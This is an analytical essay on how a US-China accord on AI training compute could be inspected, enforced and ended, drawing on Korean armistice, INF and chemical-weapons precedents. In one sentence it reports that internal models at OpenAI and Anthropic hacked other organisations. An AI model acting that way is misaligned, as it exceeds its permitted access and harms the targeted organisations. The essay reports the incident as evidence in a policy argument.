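Copying the chemical weapons rule would fix much of this. A visit would go ahead unless both members of the council voted to stop it, so China could not block it alone. The draft already limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country, which would discourage harassment. China could still prevent a formal finding, but this would matter less if both governments received the inspectors' signed record anyway.

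The draft allows five days for an explanation, which might be long enough to remove 10,000 chips from a watched building. The chips would fill 1,250 servers of eight chips each, so removing them within 24 hours would be difficult. For a suspected hidden site, the United States would do better to request the inspection at once, without waiting for an explanation.

| Design | Who may order a visit | Who can block it | Who writes the report |
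|---|---|---|---|
| Two neutrals nominated by each side | The commission, at either side's request | The two members nominated by the accused side | The team, in separate versions if it splits |
| Secretariat on the OPCW model | Any member state | 31 of the 41 council members | The secretariat's inspectors |
| Direct mutual inspection | The accusing side | The host, by breaking the accord | Each side writes its own |
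| Mixed body in the draft agreement | The council, by consensus | Either power | Inspectors whom both powers have approved |

A mixed body with the voting rule reversed seems the best of these options for two powers. It lets either power get a visit on demand, as mutual inspection does, and produces a record that neither wrote alone.

### Visits that nobody has to request

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual readings from monitoring equipment should trigger inspections automatically, so that some visits would need no accusation. They note that governments have tended not to demand challenge inspections when a great power backed the suspected cheat. The United States and China would hardly hesitate to accuse each other, but automatic triggers would still help, because neither country could vote down an inspection and neither would have to reveal its intelligence to justify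 one.

Negotiators would have to decide how many alarms should trigger an inspection. At the false-alarm rate in Kimpson's test of a power monitor, a site with 10,000 chips would average about 1.6 false alarms every five seconds. If false alarms on different chips are independent, a rule requiring alarms from 100 chips at once would almost never trigger an inspection by accident, and a large training run should still trigger one. However, a harmless job running across the whole site could raise alarms on thousands of chips together, so the operator would need a chance to explain.

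A trigger would not help with the warehouse, because an undeclared building has no meters. The accord would need automatic visits for declared facilities and visits on request for all other sites.

### Which countries could qualify?

The armistice defined neutral countries as those whose combat forces had not taken part in the fighting. For an AI accord, the more relevant test is how much the United States or China could hurt a country for reporting unwelcome findings. Most countries depend on American or Chinese companies for their models, chips or cloud services.

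Access to American AI models can end suddenly. In June 2026, according to Brookings, an American export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. An inspectorate that used American models to analyse its data could lose them in the same way, perhaps in the middle of a dispute.

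Formal alignments further reduce the number of countries that could inspect for both sides. Japan, South Korea and the European Union have joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains with 24 signatories. Sweden, Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia belong to the EU, so Switzerland is the only one of the old NNSC countries outside it. China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan has joined both groups. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter warning governments against combining Pax Silica membership with "duplicative initiatives" that have conflicting expectations. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it.

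Tran (2026) argues in *Brokerage in the Black Box* that ties to both powers can give a country influence. Even developers cannot fully explain how their models work, so governments increasingly rely on audits and certificates. Countries that run trusted auditing and certification systems can mediate between rivals. Tran examines South Korea, Singapore and India.

South Korea has the technical skill to inspect and strong reasons to keep on good terms with both powers. More than half of its semiconductor exports went to China in 2024, but it is an American ally, and Samsung and SK Hynix have relied on American waivers to supply their Chinese factories with equipment. Either power could therefore punish it. Its companies also make the memory that AI chips need, so it would be helping to inspect their customers.

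Singapore published a framework for governing AI in 2019 and has experience with certification and audits. Tran thinks its partnerships are easier to reverse than South Korea's because they concern software and standards more than factories. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft run large data centres there, and a city-state could not easily staff an inspectorate alone.

India is a leading source of AI engineers and chaired the 1954 commission for Vietnam. But it also works on AI with the United States, Japan and Australia through the Quad, which China distrusts.

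Tran describes the study as an initial exploration of three selected cases. Its evidence comes from trade, standards and diplomacy. A country that can broker a statement of principles may still be unable to get its inspectors into a Chinese army depot. Singapore seems the most plausible of the three for a limited task, such as certifying monitoring equipment or hosting a jointly trusted data centre. For visits to suspected sites, the two governments may find it easier to agree on individual inspectors than on countries. Scher and colleagues' draft uses lists of inspectors whom both governments have approved in advance.

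### Finding and paying the inspectors

Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, whereas a senior engineer working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Unlike nuclear and chemical inspectors, whose fields have few better-paid jobs, AI inspectors would have many to choose from, and their experience would make them more attractive to companies. The OPCW already loses experienced people because it limits its staff to seven years' service.

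Two hundred specialists at $1 million each would cost $200 million a year, only about 0.03 per cent of the more than $700 billion that five American technology companies are expected to invest in 2026. International organisations are not used to paying such salaries, but many of the inspectors would not need them, since technicians can count chips and check seals. The high salaries would go to people who can judge whether a record of a training run is genuine.

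Independent inspectors may be harder to secure than funding. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff. Most of those companies are American or Chinese, so the best-qualified candidates tend to have worked, or hope to work, for a firm they would be inspecting. Britain's AI Security Institute has shown that a government can recruit such people temporarily. It attracted staff from American developers for a "tour of duty", according to tomsmilton in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*. But China would probably object to inspectors who had come from American companies and expected to return to them.

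The inspectors' knowledge would also go out of date quickly. The Chemical Weapons Convention's 1997 procedures still largely work, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI capabilities to change every 6 to 24 months. An inspectorate would need regular retraining and some staff who had recently built large models.

### Why an honest government might refuse access

Even a trusted and well-paid team has to get through the door. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that governments reject most arms-control deals because the access that would reassure one side would expose the other. Their model has one state that could arm in secret and another that monitors it. Leaving out the discount that the full model applies to future gains, the first state will keep a deal if

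[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

τ is the chance that monitors detect cheating in a given period, and λ is the chance that the secret effort succeeds in that period. *S* is the most the other side can offer as a reward for compliance, *G* is what the cheat gains from success compared with being punished, and *k* is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward times the chance of losing it, either because monitors detect the effort or because it succeeds and the new weapons become known. The right side is the expected gain from cheating.

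The condition sets a minimum for τ, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. Monitoring has to be better when cheating is more likely to succeed quickly or would bring a larger advantage. Both apply to AI, because more efficient algorithms let a smaller site reach a given capability sooner. A developer might also keep a finished AI system secret, whereas Coe and Vaynman assume that a newly armed state would not hide its weapons. Only the monitors could then expose the breach, so monitoring would have to be better still.

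There is also a maximum level of access, set by the security requirement. Above it, the monitoring state learns so much about the other's weaknesses that it would gain more by exploiting them than by keeping the deal. A deal is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. If access revealed nothing except compliance, some level of monitoring would always satisfy both sides, however tempting it was to cheat.

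Iraq is their most striking case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it continued to obstruct inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of his security service. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had reportedly penetrated earlier inspection teams. Inspections of these sites would have revealed how he was protected as well as whether he had weapons. American officials took his resistance as evidence that he had weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Similarly, a Chinese refusal to open the warehouse might mean that it contained AI chips, or only that it contained other military secrets.

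Governments have sometimes reduced the conflict by limiting what inspectors can see. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for intermediate-range missiles, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The INF Treaty provided for more limited inspections. At the missile factory, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. In a later book, Vaynman argues that domestic change, such as a new leader, can also make rivals willing to take a calculated risk on intensive verification.

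Coe and Vaynman chose their cases, so the cases don't show how often the conflict is decisive, but they do show why a neutral inspectorate is attractive and why it is not a complete solution. In principle, a third party could see everything and report only whether a state was complying. But each side would have to trust it to report cheating and to keep spies out, and Iraq had good reason to doubt that the inspectors could keep them out.

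### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how a technology's civilian uses affect the prospects for limiting its military ones, and *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies that work to computing. Under this theory, an AI data centre is difficult to inspect. A missile silo is easy to recognise and has no civilian use, whereas a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons in a factory full of commercial secrets. A large cluster of AI chips lies somewhere in between, since it is physically conspicuous but can do both civilian and military work.

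Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, argues that improving the monitors can increase the risk of exposing secrets. AI that can spot an undeclared training run can also extract sensitive information from data that look harmless. Weekly totals might reveal when a laboratory starts its experiments, and patterns of breakdowns might show how reliable a country's computing is in a crisis. The inspected government also has to consider what a future AI system could infer from records its rival has stored.

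A government that fears this will release less data. The other side is then less certain of compliance, and domestic opponents of the accord can use the uncertainty to demand more intrusive checks, which increases the first government's fear. Something similar happened in 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven. Neither side could use instruments to determine the right number, because each number reflected how much doubt a government would tolerate. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

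Daley's remedy is "filterability", or separating the evidence of compliance from everything else a monitor might learn. The INF sensor was a simple example. For AI, the equipment might show only that no declared limit had been passed, and the inspected side could check what the equipment had collected, kept and disclosed. Engineers would test how much information leaked when someone queried the equipment many times or combined its answers with other data.

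Some researchers are optimistic about such tools. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks they could make AI agreements credible without forcing governments or companies to reveal secrets. Baker and colleagues expect checks on compute to be less intrusive than checks on other resources, such as electricity or algorithms. *Verification for International AI Governance* rates rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort.

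Daley is more cautious. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six narrowly defined tasks, but whether filtering would withstand a determined state is still conjecture. Filtering cannot prevent all leakage, or limit what intelligence agencies infer from satellites, hiring or power use. The two governments would still have to decide how much doubt to accept.

Filtering would also require a change to Scher and colleagues' draft, under which the technical body must pass everything it receives to both powers. They included this rule because they believe that each power will insist on reaching its own conclusions. But the rule removes the main benefit of a third party, since Beijing would receive whatever the inspectors learn about an American laboratory. As a compromise, the body could give both governments the result of every check and release the underlying records only when a result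 is disputed, and then only the records relevant to the dispute.

The two countries could test such arrangements before negotiating limits. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty later adopted. Daley regards this as evidence that technical work can come before political agreement, but thinks AI would need much shorter cycles of testing and revision.

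## Would the United States and China each gain by keeping such an accord?

However good the inspectors are, each government will compare what it could gain by cheating with what it could lose. In Korea, both sides had more to lose than gain by breaking the ceasefire, since an attack risked a ruinous war. This was not true of the limit on weapons, because the NNSC was unlikely to find a few smuggled fighter aircraft, and smuggling them in risked little more than an argument at Panmunjom.

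For an AI accord, the comparison depends on three quantities, and much of the disagreement is about how large they are.

### When cheating pays

Let *p* be the chance that the other side catches the cheating in time to respond. *G* is what the cheat gains if nobody catches it in time, and *L* is what it loses if somebody does. Keeping the accord pays when

(1 − *p*) × *G* < *p* × *L*

or, rearranged,

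*p* > *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*)

| Loss compared with gain | Keeping the accord pays if *p* is above |
|---|---|
| *L* is ten times *G* | 9% |
| *L* is three times *G* | 25% |
| *L* equals *G* | 50% |
| *G* is three times *L* | 75% |
| *G* is ten times *L* | 91% |

Inspectors raise *p*. Deterrence and trade raise *L* by giving a government more to lose from a rupture, and so more reason to comply. Coe and Vaynman's condition for keeping a deal is similar but also includes rewards for compliance.

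Monitors have to catch cheating before the cheat benefits, which becomes harder as algorithms improve. Suppose they have a 10 per cent chance each month of discovering a hidden site with 10,000 H100-class chips. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes that site about 290 days, so they have about a 63 per cent chance of discovering it before the run finishes. If algorithms became six times more efficient over a year, the site could get the same result in about 48 days, and the chance of discovering it in time would fall to about 15 per cent. To deter cheating, the loss from being caught would then have to be about 5.5 times the gain from finishing the run, up from about 0.6 times a year earlier.

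*G* depends on what the accord prohibits. In the reference case, a government may train models of any size as long as it declares the large runs, so a cheat gains only secrecy. Under a cap or a halt, an undeclared run could also put the cheat ahead of a rival that complied, so such an accord needs better monitors or heavier penalties.

### False accusations and fear

The formula assumes that an honest government has nothing to fear, but monitors can accuse one by mistake. Call the chance of that *f*, and suppose that the accused government suffers the full loss. Keeping the accord then pays when

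(1 − *p*) × *G* < (*p* − *f*) × *L*

If *L* is three times *G* and *f* is 10 per cent, *p* must exceed about 33 per cent instead of 25. Heavier penalties also increase the harm from a false accusation, so a government that doubts the inspectors may refuse to sign even if it means to comply.

Fear that the other side will cheat also makes an accord harder to keep, because a secret programme then offers insurance as well as advantage. If a government values the two equally, its gain from cheating doubles. With *L* still three times the original *G*, the required *p* rises from 25 to 40 per cent. Both governments might comply if each trusted the other to do so, but cheat if neither did. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the pessimistic version in September 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

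The formula also treats each country as a single decision-maker. A company might hide a run that its government would prefer to declare, because the company would collect most of the gain while the whole country bore the loss. A government that leaves an accord openly, as the United States left the Iran deal in 2018, does not have to worry about detection.

### Chips as leverage

The two countries would start from very unequal positions. Epoch AI attributes only about 5 per cent of the world's frontier AI chips to China. China's true share of computing capacity is probably higher, because some of the chips with unidentified owners may be Chinese-owned and Chinese companies rent chips abroad.

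Chinese models are behind too, though the size of the gap is less clear. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of the Chinese technology company Huawei, wondered aloud whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to run into the risks that American companies were debating. This is fairly good evidence of a gap, since Xu had no obvious reason to play down his own country's industry. The US government accuses Chinese companies of distillation, or training their models on the outputs of American ones. If the accusation is right, a lead in models is easier to erode than a lead in chips.

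The United States bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China. Bessent said in an interview that the best chip China can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200 (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips, but he thought that effort was probably many years behind.

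On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department extended the controls to chips that Chinese companies use remotely. Data centres abroad must now identify their end users if they serve companies in countries such as China and Russia (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need additional licences because buyers there might pass the chips on. The measure is an interim final rule (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*), so it applies now but the department can still revise it.

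These controls show that monitors would have to look beyond the two countries' borders, since a Chinese company can train a model on chips in Malaysia. The new duty to identify end users would help monitors do this. But the controls also reduce Washington's leverage. It can't threaten to withhold chips that it already refuses to sell, and its threat to stop selling H200s is weak if China hardly buys any. Letting China buy better chips in return for compliance would raise *L*, but it would also give China more computing power to misuse if it cheated.

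Trade gives each side more ways to hurt the other. The United States can raise tariffs, and China can restrict exports of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need. When China did so in 2025 in response to American tariffs, supplies to the United States and other countries fell.

A penalty deters only if the other side expects to suffer it. American investigators suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to the company. Trump suggested the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. A president who values good relations might also hold back from punishing a breach of an AI accord, and a government that expected this would estimate *L* to be well below the penalty written into the accord.

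### Do shared dangers make racing less attractive?

Supporters of an accord argue that winning the race would be worth less than it seems. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, an American think tank, says that the two governments need only recognise how much both would lose if people lost control of the most capable models, even if they do not trust each other. Its most concrete evidence comes from July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that internal models had hacked other organisations. Both companies paused training on their new models and largely resumed after strengthening their safeguards.

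In the model, this danger lowers *G*. Suppose that a successful secret run is worth 10 units, but has a one in ten chance of causing an accident that costs the cheat 50. The expected gain is then

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4

If *L* is 5 units, the *p* needed to deter cheating falls from 67 to 44 per cent.

The argument can persuade only a government that believes in the danger, and Beijing seems more worried about other threats. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on 13 September 2026 that put threats to social stability, such as deepfakes and influence operations, first and cyber threats second. It did not mention human extinction, as Thorbecke (2026) points out in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*. Beijing has dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" and sees calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. Trump warned in Shenzhen that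 regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

The Center for American Progress replies that the Chinese Communist Party has its own reason to care, because AI that caused chaos across the country could threaten its rule. The think tank suspects that Beijing fears a rushed American model more than any Chinese one. This is an outsider's guess about Chinese thinking, but if it is right, the reference case would give China something it wants, because American companies would have to declare their largest runs.

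Both governments have also warned that AI could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*, a study of the agencies involved on each side, suggests that this may be the easiest subject for early technical talks, because neither country wants third parties to gain such capabilities. But counting chips does little to stop people from misusing models that anyone can download, including many Chinese ones. Fear of misuse is therefore a better argument for rules on releasing models than for monitoring compute.

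Fear of losing control supports a fuller treaty more strongly than it supports the reference case, because the reference case allows dangerous runs as long as developers declare them. Declarations would still give each side some warning and might make a later cap easier to negotiate.

Some cooperation would benefit each country whatever the other did. The Center for American Progress wants both countries to publish their research on keeping AI under control, and thinks the United States might benefit even if China published nothing, because Chinese developers could use the American methods to make their own models safer. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) similarly argues that the United States can have a national security interest in working with China on AI safety without trusting China, sharing the best American models or slowing down. A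 promise to cooperate in these ways would need no inspectors, because cheating on it would not matter much, but it would not limit anything either.

### Could a lead in AI be decisive?

If AI speeds up its own development enough, a country only slightly ahead might widen its lead until its rival could no longer catch up. The leading country could then have a decisive advantage in war, espionage and the economy.

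Michaela Dodge, of the National Institute for Public Policy, and the physicist Michael Hochberg argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) that the United States can keep its military edge only by developing AI as fast as possible. Bessent likewise calls the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

If the lead would be decisive, the incentive to keep an accord looks very weak. When *G* is a hundred times *L*, monitors need a 99 per cent chance of catching a cheat in time, and no existing method comes close to that for hidden sites. A government that expected to win might ignore *L* altogether, assuming its defeated rival could not punish it.

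However, a secret run would have to outdo the other side's open work. In the reference case the United States would still be training its largest models, so a hidden Chinese site with 10,000 chips would need a remarkable algorithm to overtake declared American facilities that had far more. Under a halt, the same site could overtake a rival that had stopped. The prospect of a decisive lead is therefore a strong objection to a halt that monitors cannot check well, but a much weaker one to an accord that only requires declarations.

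The same prospect also gives both governments a reason to want limits, because each could lose everything if the other won the race. That risk matters more to a government that doubts it will win. Washington may be confident enough to prefer the race, while Beijing has more reason to worry about losing it. But such doubts also make cheating more attractive as insurance, so they could lead a government to sign an accord and then break it.

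Nobody can measure *G* in advance. An American president who believed a decisive lead was a year away would probably reject an accord that seemed sensible to someone who expected neither country to pull far ahead.

### Who would gain from a freeze?

Dodge and Hochberg argue that China wants arms control because it is behind, and that China would use it to slow the United States down while continuing to advance in secret. They say that American courts enforce treaties against American companies, but that the Chinese Communist Party would make sure its own members ignored the rules.

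The first part of the argument depends on how negotiators write the limit. Suppose the largest American run uses 100 units of compute and the largest Chinese run uses 60. A common ceiling of 100 would stop the Americans and let China catch up, which is the outcome Dodge and Hochberg fear. If each side instead froze at its current level, the United States would keep its lead as long as both complied. SALT I also set unequal totals, but the United States, which had fewer launchers, was ahead in other weapons. China would have no such compensation for remaining permanently second in AI.

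Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, warned before the September talks that safety discussions could become another attempt to contain China's rise. This casts some doubt on the claim that Beijing wants a slowdown. China has promoted international rules for AI, but it has been much less keen on limiting the speed of development.

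The point about enforcement is harder to answer. In the model, *p*, the chance of detection, would be lower in China, because an American company that hid a large run would have to worry about journalists, courts and its own employees. If *L* equals *G*, a 70 per cent chance of detection in the United States would deter cheating there, while a 40 per cent chance in China would not. Inspectors in China would have to find violations that a free press would help to expose in America. Both governments would probably insist on the same inspection rules, so American companies would have to accept checks designed for a more secretive country.

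American compliance isn't certain either. The American side ended inspections in Korea and withdrew from the Iran deal. It did both openly, which is easier to respond to than secret cheating but ends the arrangement just as surely.

Dodge and Hochberg also point to Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which other governments knew about but did not act on. Better inspectors would not have helped, because the problem was a low *L*, which depends on how the parties respond to a breach. The example supports Dodge and Hochberg's case against relying on a treaty text, but it is not evidence that rivals can always hide what they are doing.

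### Does arms control fit a technology with so many uses?

Most arms control works by counting weapons and capping their number. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that this method does not suit AI, because the same AI serves civilian and military purposes. In a passage they credit largely to Anthropic's Claude, they argue that the competition is really over industrial inputs, such as chips, factories, electricity and skilled people.

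Dodge and Hochberg are right that inspectors can't sort AI models into civilian and military ones. Inspectors wouldn't need to under an accord on compute, which limits or registers an input whatever its purpose. Dodge and Hochberg themselves want to control chips, through strict export rules on hardware, cloud access and even "the chips already in the wild". If American officials can track chips well enough to keep them from China, they can also supply much of the information that an accord would need. If smugglers regularly evade those officials, hidden capacity will be a problem for both the accord and the export controls.

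Washington can restrict exports without China's consent, whereas monitors need access to Chinese facilities. But Washington learns nothing from export controls about what China does with the chips it makes or already owns, and the controls encourage China to make more chips. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's hold on the key inputs has a half-life of five to ten years. If so, the United States has more to offer China now than it will have later, which is a reason to negotiate early.

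In the model, a broad limit's cost to ordinary businesses also raises *G* for both sides, because it makes compliance more expensive. The reference case avoids most of this cost because businesses can keep using their chips, although they would have to put up with inspectors.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have not negotiated over anything like the reference case. Their first official dialogue on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024 and did not continue after the American administration changed. Later in 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Xi and Trump discussed AI again in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing on it, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). China announced a new dialogue as a result of that summit, but Washington at first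 issued no matching statement.

Both governments published accounts of the next summit, held in Washington in September. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced a channel for AI incidents and the Super Intelligence Dialogue, "to exchange views on risks and benefits". According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), China's one-page statement also included both. Neither government has publicly defined an incident, and Berkowitz notes that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

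The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November produced less in writing. Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account was that AI should always remain under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) gives the phrase as "minimum guardrails". Word of the understanding on military AI came from Bessent, who described it on television the next day.

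| Date | Subject | Form | Still undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | Regular dialogue on AI | Written statements from both governments | Agenda and participants |
| September 2026 | Channel for AI incidents | Written statements from both governments | What counts as an incident, and what to report |
| September 2026 | Memorandum on military crisis communications | Chinese written statement; the two sides agreed to sign it later | Any application to AI |
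| November 2026 | "Joint guardrails" | Trump's spoken remarks | Everything but the phrase |
| November 2026 | Humans involved in major military decisions made with AI | Bessent's television interview | How either side would check |

So far, neither government has given up anything it could gain much by keeping. An incident channel has a low *G*, since a government that fails to report an accident mostly saves itself embarrassment. The channel could still be useful in a crisis, as the MAC was after the axe killings of 1976. But its survival would be weak evidence that either country would keep a promise to declare its most valuable training runs.

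American officials have also tried to limit how far the talks go. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). That seems to rule out an international inspectorate, though perhaps not direct checks between the two countries.

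Even leaders who wanted an accord would struggle to carry it out at present. Asia Society finds that neither country has officials with both authority and an understanding of the most advanced models. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, for example, tests leading companies' models only by voluntary agreement and cannot stop a release. China has no agency with a clear mandate to judge the risks of such models. Asia Society expects the talks to take at least one to two years and to produce a set of narrow measures instead of a single arms-control treaty. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

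## What happens when a breach is found, and when should an interim accord end?

Fred Iklé, who called the NNSC "worse than useless", asked in January 1961 what should happen after one side catches the other breaking an arms agreement. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) recounts that Iklé thought the debate at the time paid too much attention to detection. A report from inspectors changes nothing unless the injured side is able and willing to respond. A government planning to cheat may accept a high risk of discovery if it expects to talk its way out of the response or withstand it.

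### Why getting even does not deter

*The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960), a RAND Corporation study, examines four consequences of getting caught. World opinion may turn against the violator. The injured country may react politically. It may rearm until it is as strong as it would have been without the agreement, or it may rearm beyond that level.

Iklé expected little from world opinion, because people soon forget. Economic and political sanctions would worry a cautious government more than a reckless one, and the injured country might drop them to protect other policies it cared about more. Rearming only to restore the balance was also a weak deterrent. Iklé summed up the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even", because a country that cheated undetected would gain an advantage, while one that was caught would be no worse off than if there had been no agreement.

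In the formula *p* > *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*), this is the case where *L*, the loss from getting caught, is zero. Monitors would then need a 100 per cent chance of catching the cheat in time just to make it indifferent between cheating and complying. Iklé concluded that the injured country had to show beforehand that it would go beyond restoring the balance, even though this meant spending more on defence and risking a faster arms race.

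Under the reference case, the injured side would restore the balance by no longer declaring its own large training runs. That would be a weak penalty for a government that had already decided to hide one. A stronger penalty would have to come from trade, technology or military policy. Under a halt, the injured side could resume training, but the cheat would have a head start, and the injured side might not be able to catch up.

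Roberts revisited Iklé's pessimism forty years later. By then the United States had joined more than 30 arms-control measures, many with their own bodies to handle breaches. But governments rarely act against cheating that does not threaten them. Middle Eastern members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian governments took little interest in Iraq's. Many American allies also distrusted American evidence after the Reagan administration failed to persuade them that the Soviet Union and its partners had used chemical and biological weapons in Asia. Roberts adds that allies may find it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to help punish the cheating.

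If either the United States or China broke an AI accord, the other should probably expect to act alone, because most other countries count both as major trading partners and would have even more reason to stay out of the dispute.

### How suspension can finish off an accord

The usual legal remedy for a breach is suspension. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, as published by FCDO (1980), the British foreign ministry, lets a party to a bilateral treaty end it or suspend it "in whole or in part" if the other party commits a material breach. A breach is material if a party repudiates the treaty without a legal ground or violates a provision essential to its purpose. Under the reference case, hiding a large training run would surely be a material breach, but filing a declaration a week late probably would not.

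Suspension is milder than termination. It frees both parties from the suspended terms for a time, but the treaty still exists and neither party may obstruct the resumption of those terms. The UNC relied on much the same reasoning in Korea more than a decade before the convention.

The convention's procedure is slow and could last 31 months. The injured party must give written notice with its reasons, then wait at least three months unless the case is especially urgent. If the other party objects, the parties have twelve months to settle the dispute. Either can then call for a five-member conciliation commission, which may take four months to form and another year to report, and its conclusions are not binding. The United States has signed the convention but never ratified it, so an AI accord would need its own, faster procedure. The convention allows this, because its rules on breach do not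 override those in the parties' own treaty.

The end of the INF Treaty shows how suspension can go wrong. The United States publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014, according to *The U.S. Suspends INF Treaty, Begins Withdrawal from the Agreement*, by the Polish research institute PISM. In December 2018 Washington gave Russia 60 days to comply. On 2 February 2019 it suspended its own obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal, which it would cancel only if Russia destroyed the missiles in question.

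President Putin suspended Russia's participation the same day and promised a "symmetrical" response (*United States Initiates Withdrawal from Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, 2019). Russia had long accused the United States of violations too, and Putin's formal decree in March was to last until Washington ended those alleged violations or the treaty terminated (Isachenkov, *Putin suspends Russian obligations under INF nuclear pact*, 2019). The treaty ended in August, and both countries could then deploy the banned missiles anywhere in the world (Leone, *U.S., Russia Withdraw From INF Treaty*).

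The American suspension was meant to bring Russia back into compliance, but it gave Russia an excuse to do openly what Washington said Russia had been doing in secret. Washington also had other reasons to leave. PISM notes that the Trump administration thought the treaty held the United States back in its competition with China, which had never joined. A government that already wants to leave an accord can use a real breach to justify leaving.

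Aljahani (2020), a legal scholar, argues that deciding whether the two suspensions were lawful requires evidence for each side's accusations, and suggests arbitration, mediation or a court. The United States and China are unlikely to let a court decide such a question about their most valuable technology, but they might let inspectors establish the facts.

Suspending a whole AI accord would also send the monitors home just when the injured side most needed them. Negotiators could prevent this by agreeing that a breach can justify suspending limits or trade benefits, but never inspections. The UNC did the opposite in Korea, where it ended inspections a year before it dropped the weapons limit.

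### Responses that match the breach

Daley recommends that the parties agree in advance what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences will be. He favours graduated ones, such as closer inspection or the loss of access to each other's markets. A graduated scale for the reference case might look like this.

| Breach | First response | If it continues or recurs |
|---|---|---|
| Late or incomplete declaration | A deadline for correcting it | Extra inspections at that facility |
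| Refused access or missing records | Extra inspections, with the chips switched off until the records check out | The injured side stops sharing advance details of its own runs |
| Undeclared site | The chips move to a declared facility | Limits on chip sales or cloud services |
| Completed undeclared run | Wider trade measures and outside tests of the model | The injured side may suspend every term except inspection |

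Starting with extra inspections protects an honest government from a false accusation. In the earlier example, *L* was three times *G* and monitors wrongly accused an honest government 10 per cent of the time, so they needed about a 33 per cent chance of catching a cheat. Suppose an extra visit must confirm each accusation before any heavy penalty. If the visit happens quickly, clears nine in ten honest governments and exposes nine in ten cheats, the required chance falls to about 29 per cent.

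A limited penalty is also easier to impose. A president who fears a rupture with Beijing might hesitate to cancel an accord over one hidden site but still be willing to suspend a category of chip sales for six months. The penalty would be smaller, but a government considering cheating would have more reason to expect it.

Iklé's objection still applies to the lower steps. If the worst consequence of refusing access is another inspection, a government might keep refusing and tolerate the inspections so it can continue cheating. Repeated breaches should therefore bring stronger responses automatically. The early steps should not require a vote by the supervising council, because the accused government could block them. The inspectors' signed record could trigger extra inspections directly, while each government could decide for itself whether to impose trade measures.

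Sanctions have a mixed record. Roberts reports that Robert Gallucci, who negotiated with North Korea for the United States in the 1990s, said sanctions helped produce the decisions Washington wanted. But North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and later built nuclear weapons, so any effect was temporary.

### Time to detect and time to respond

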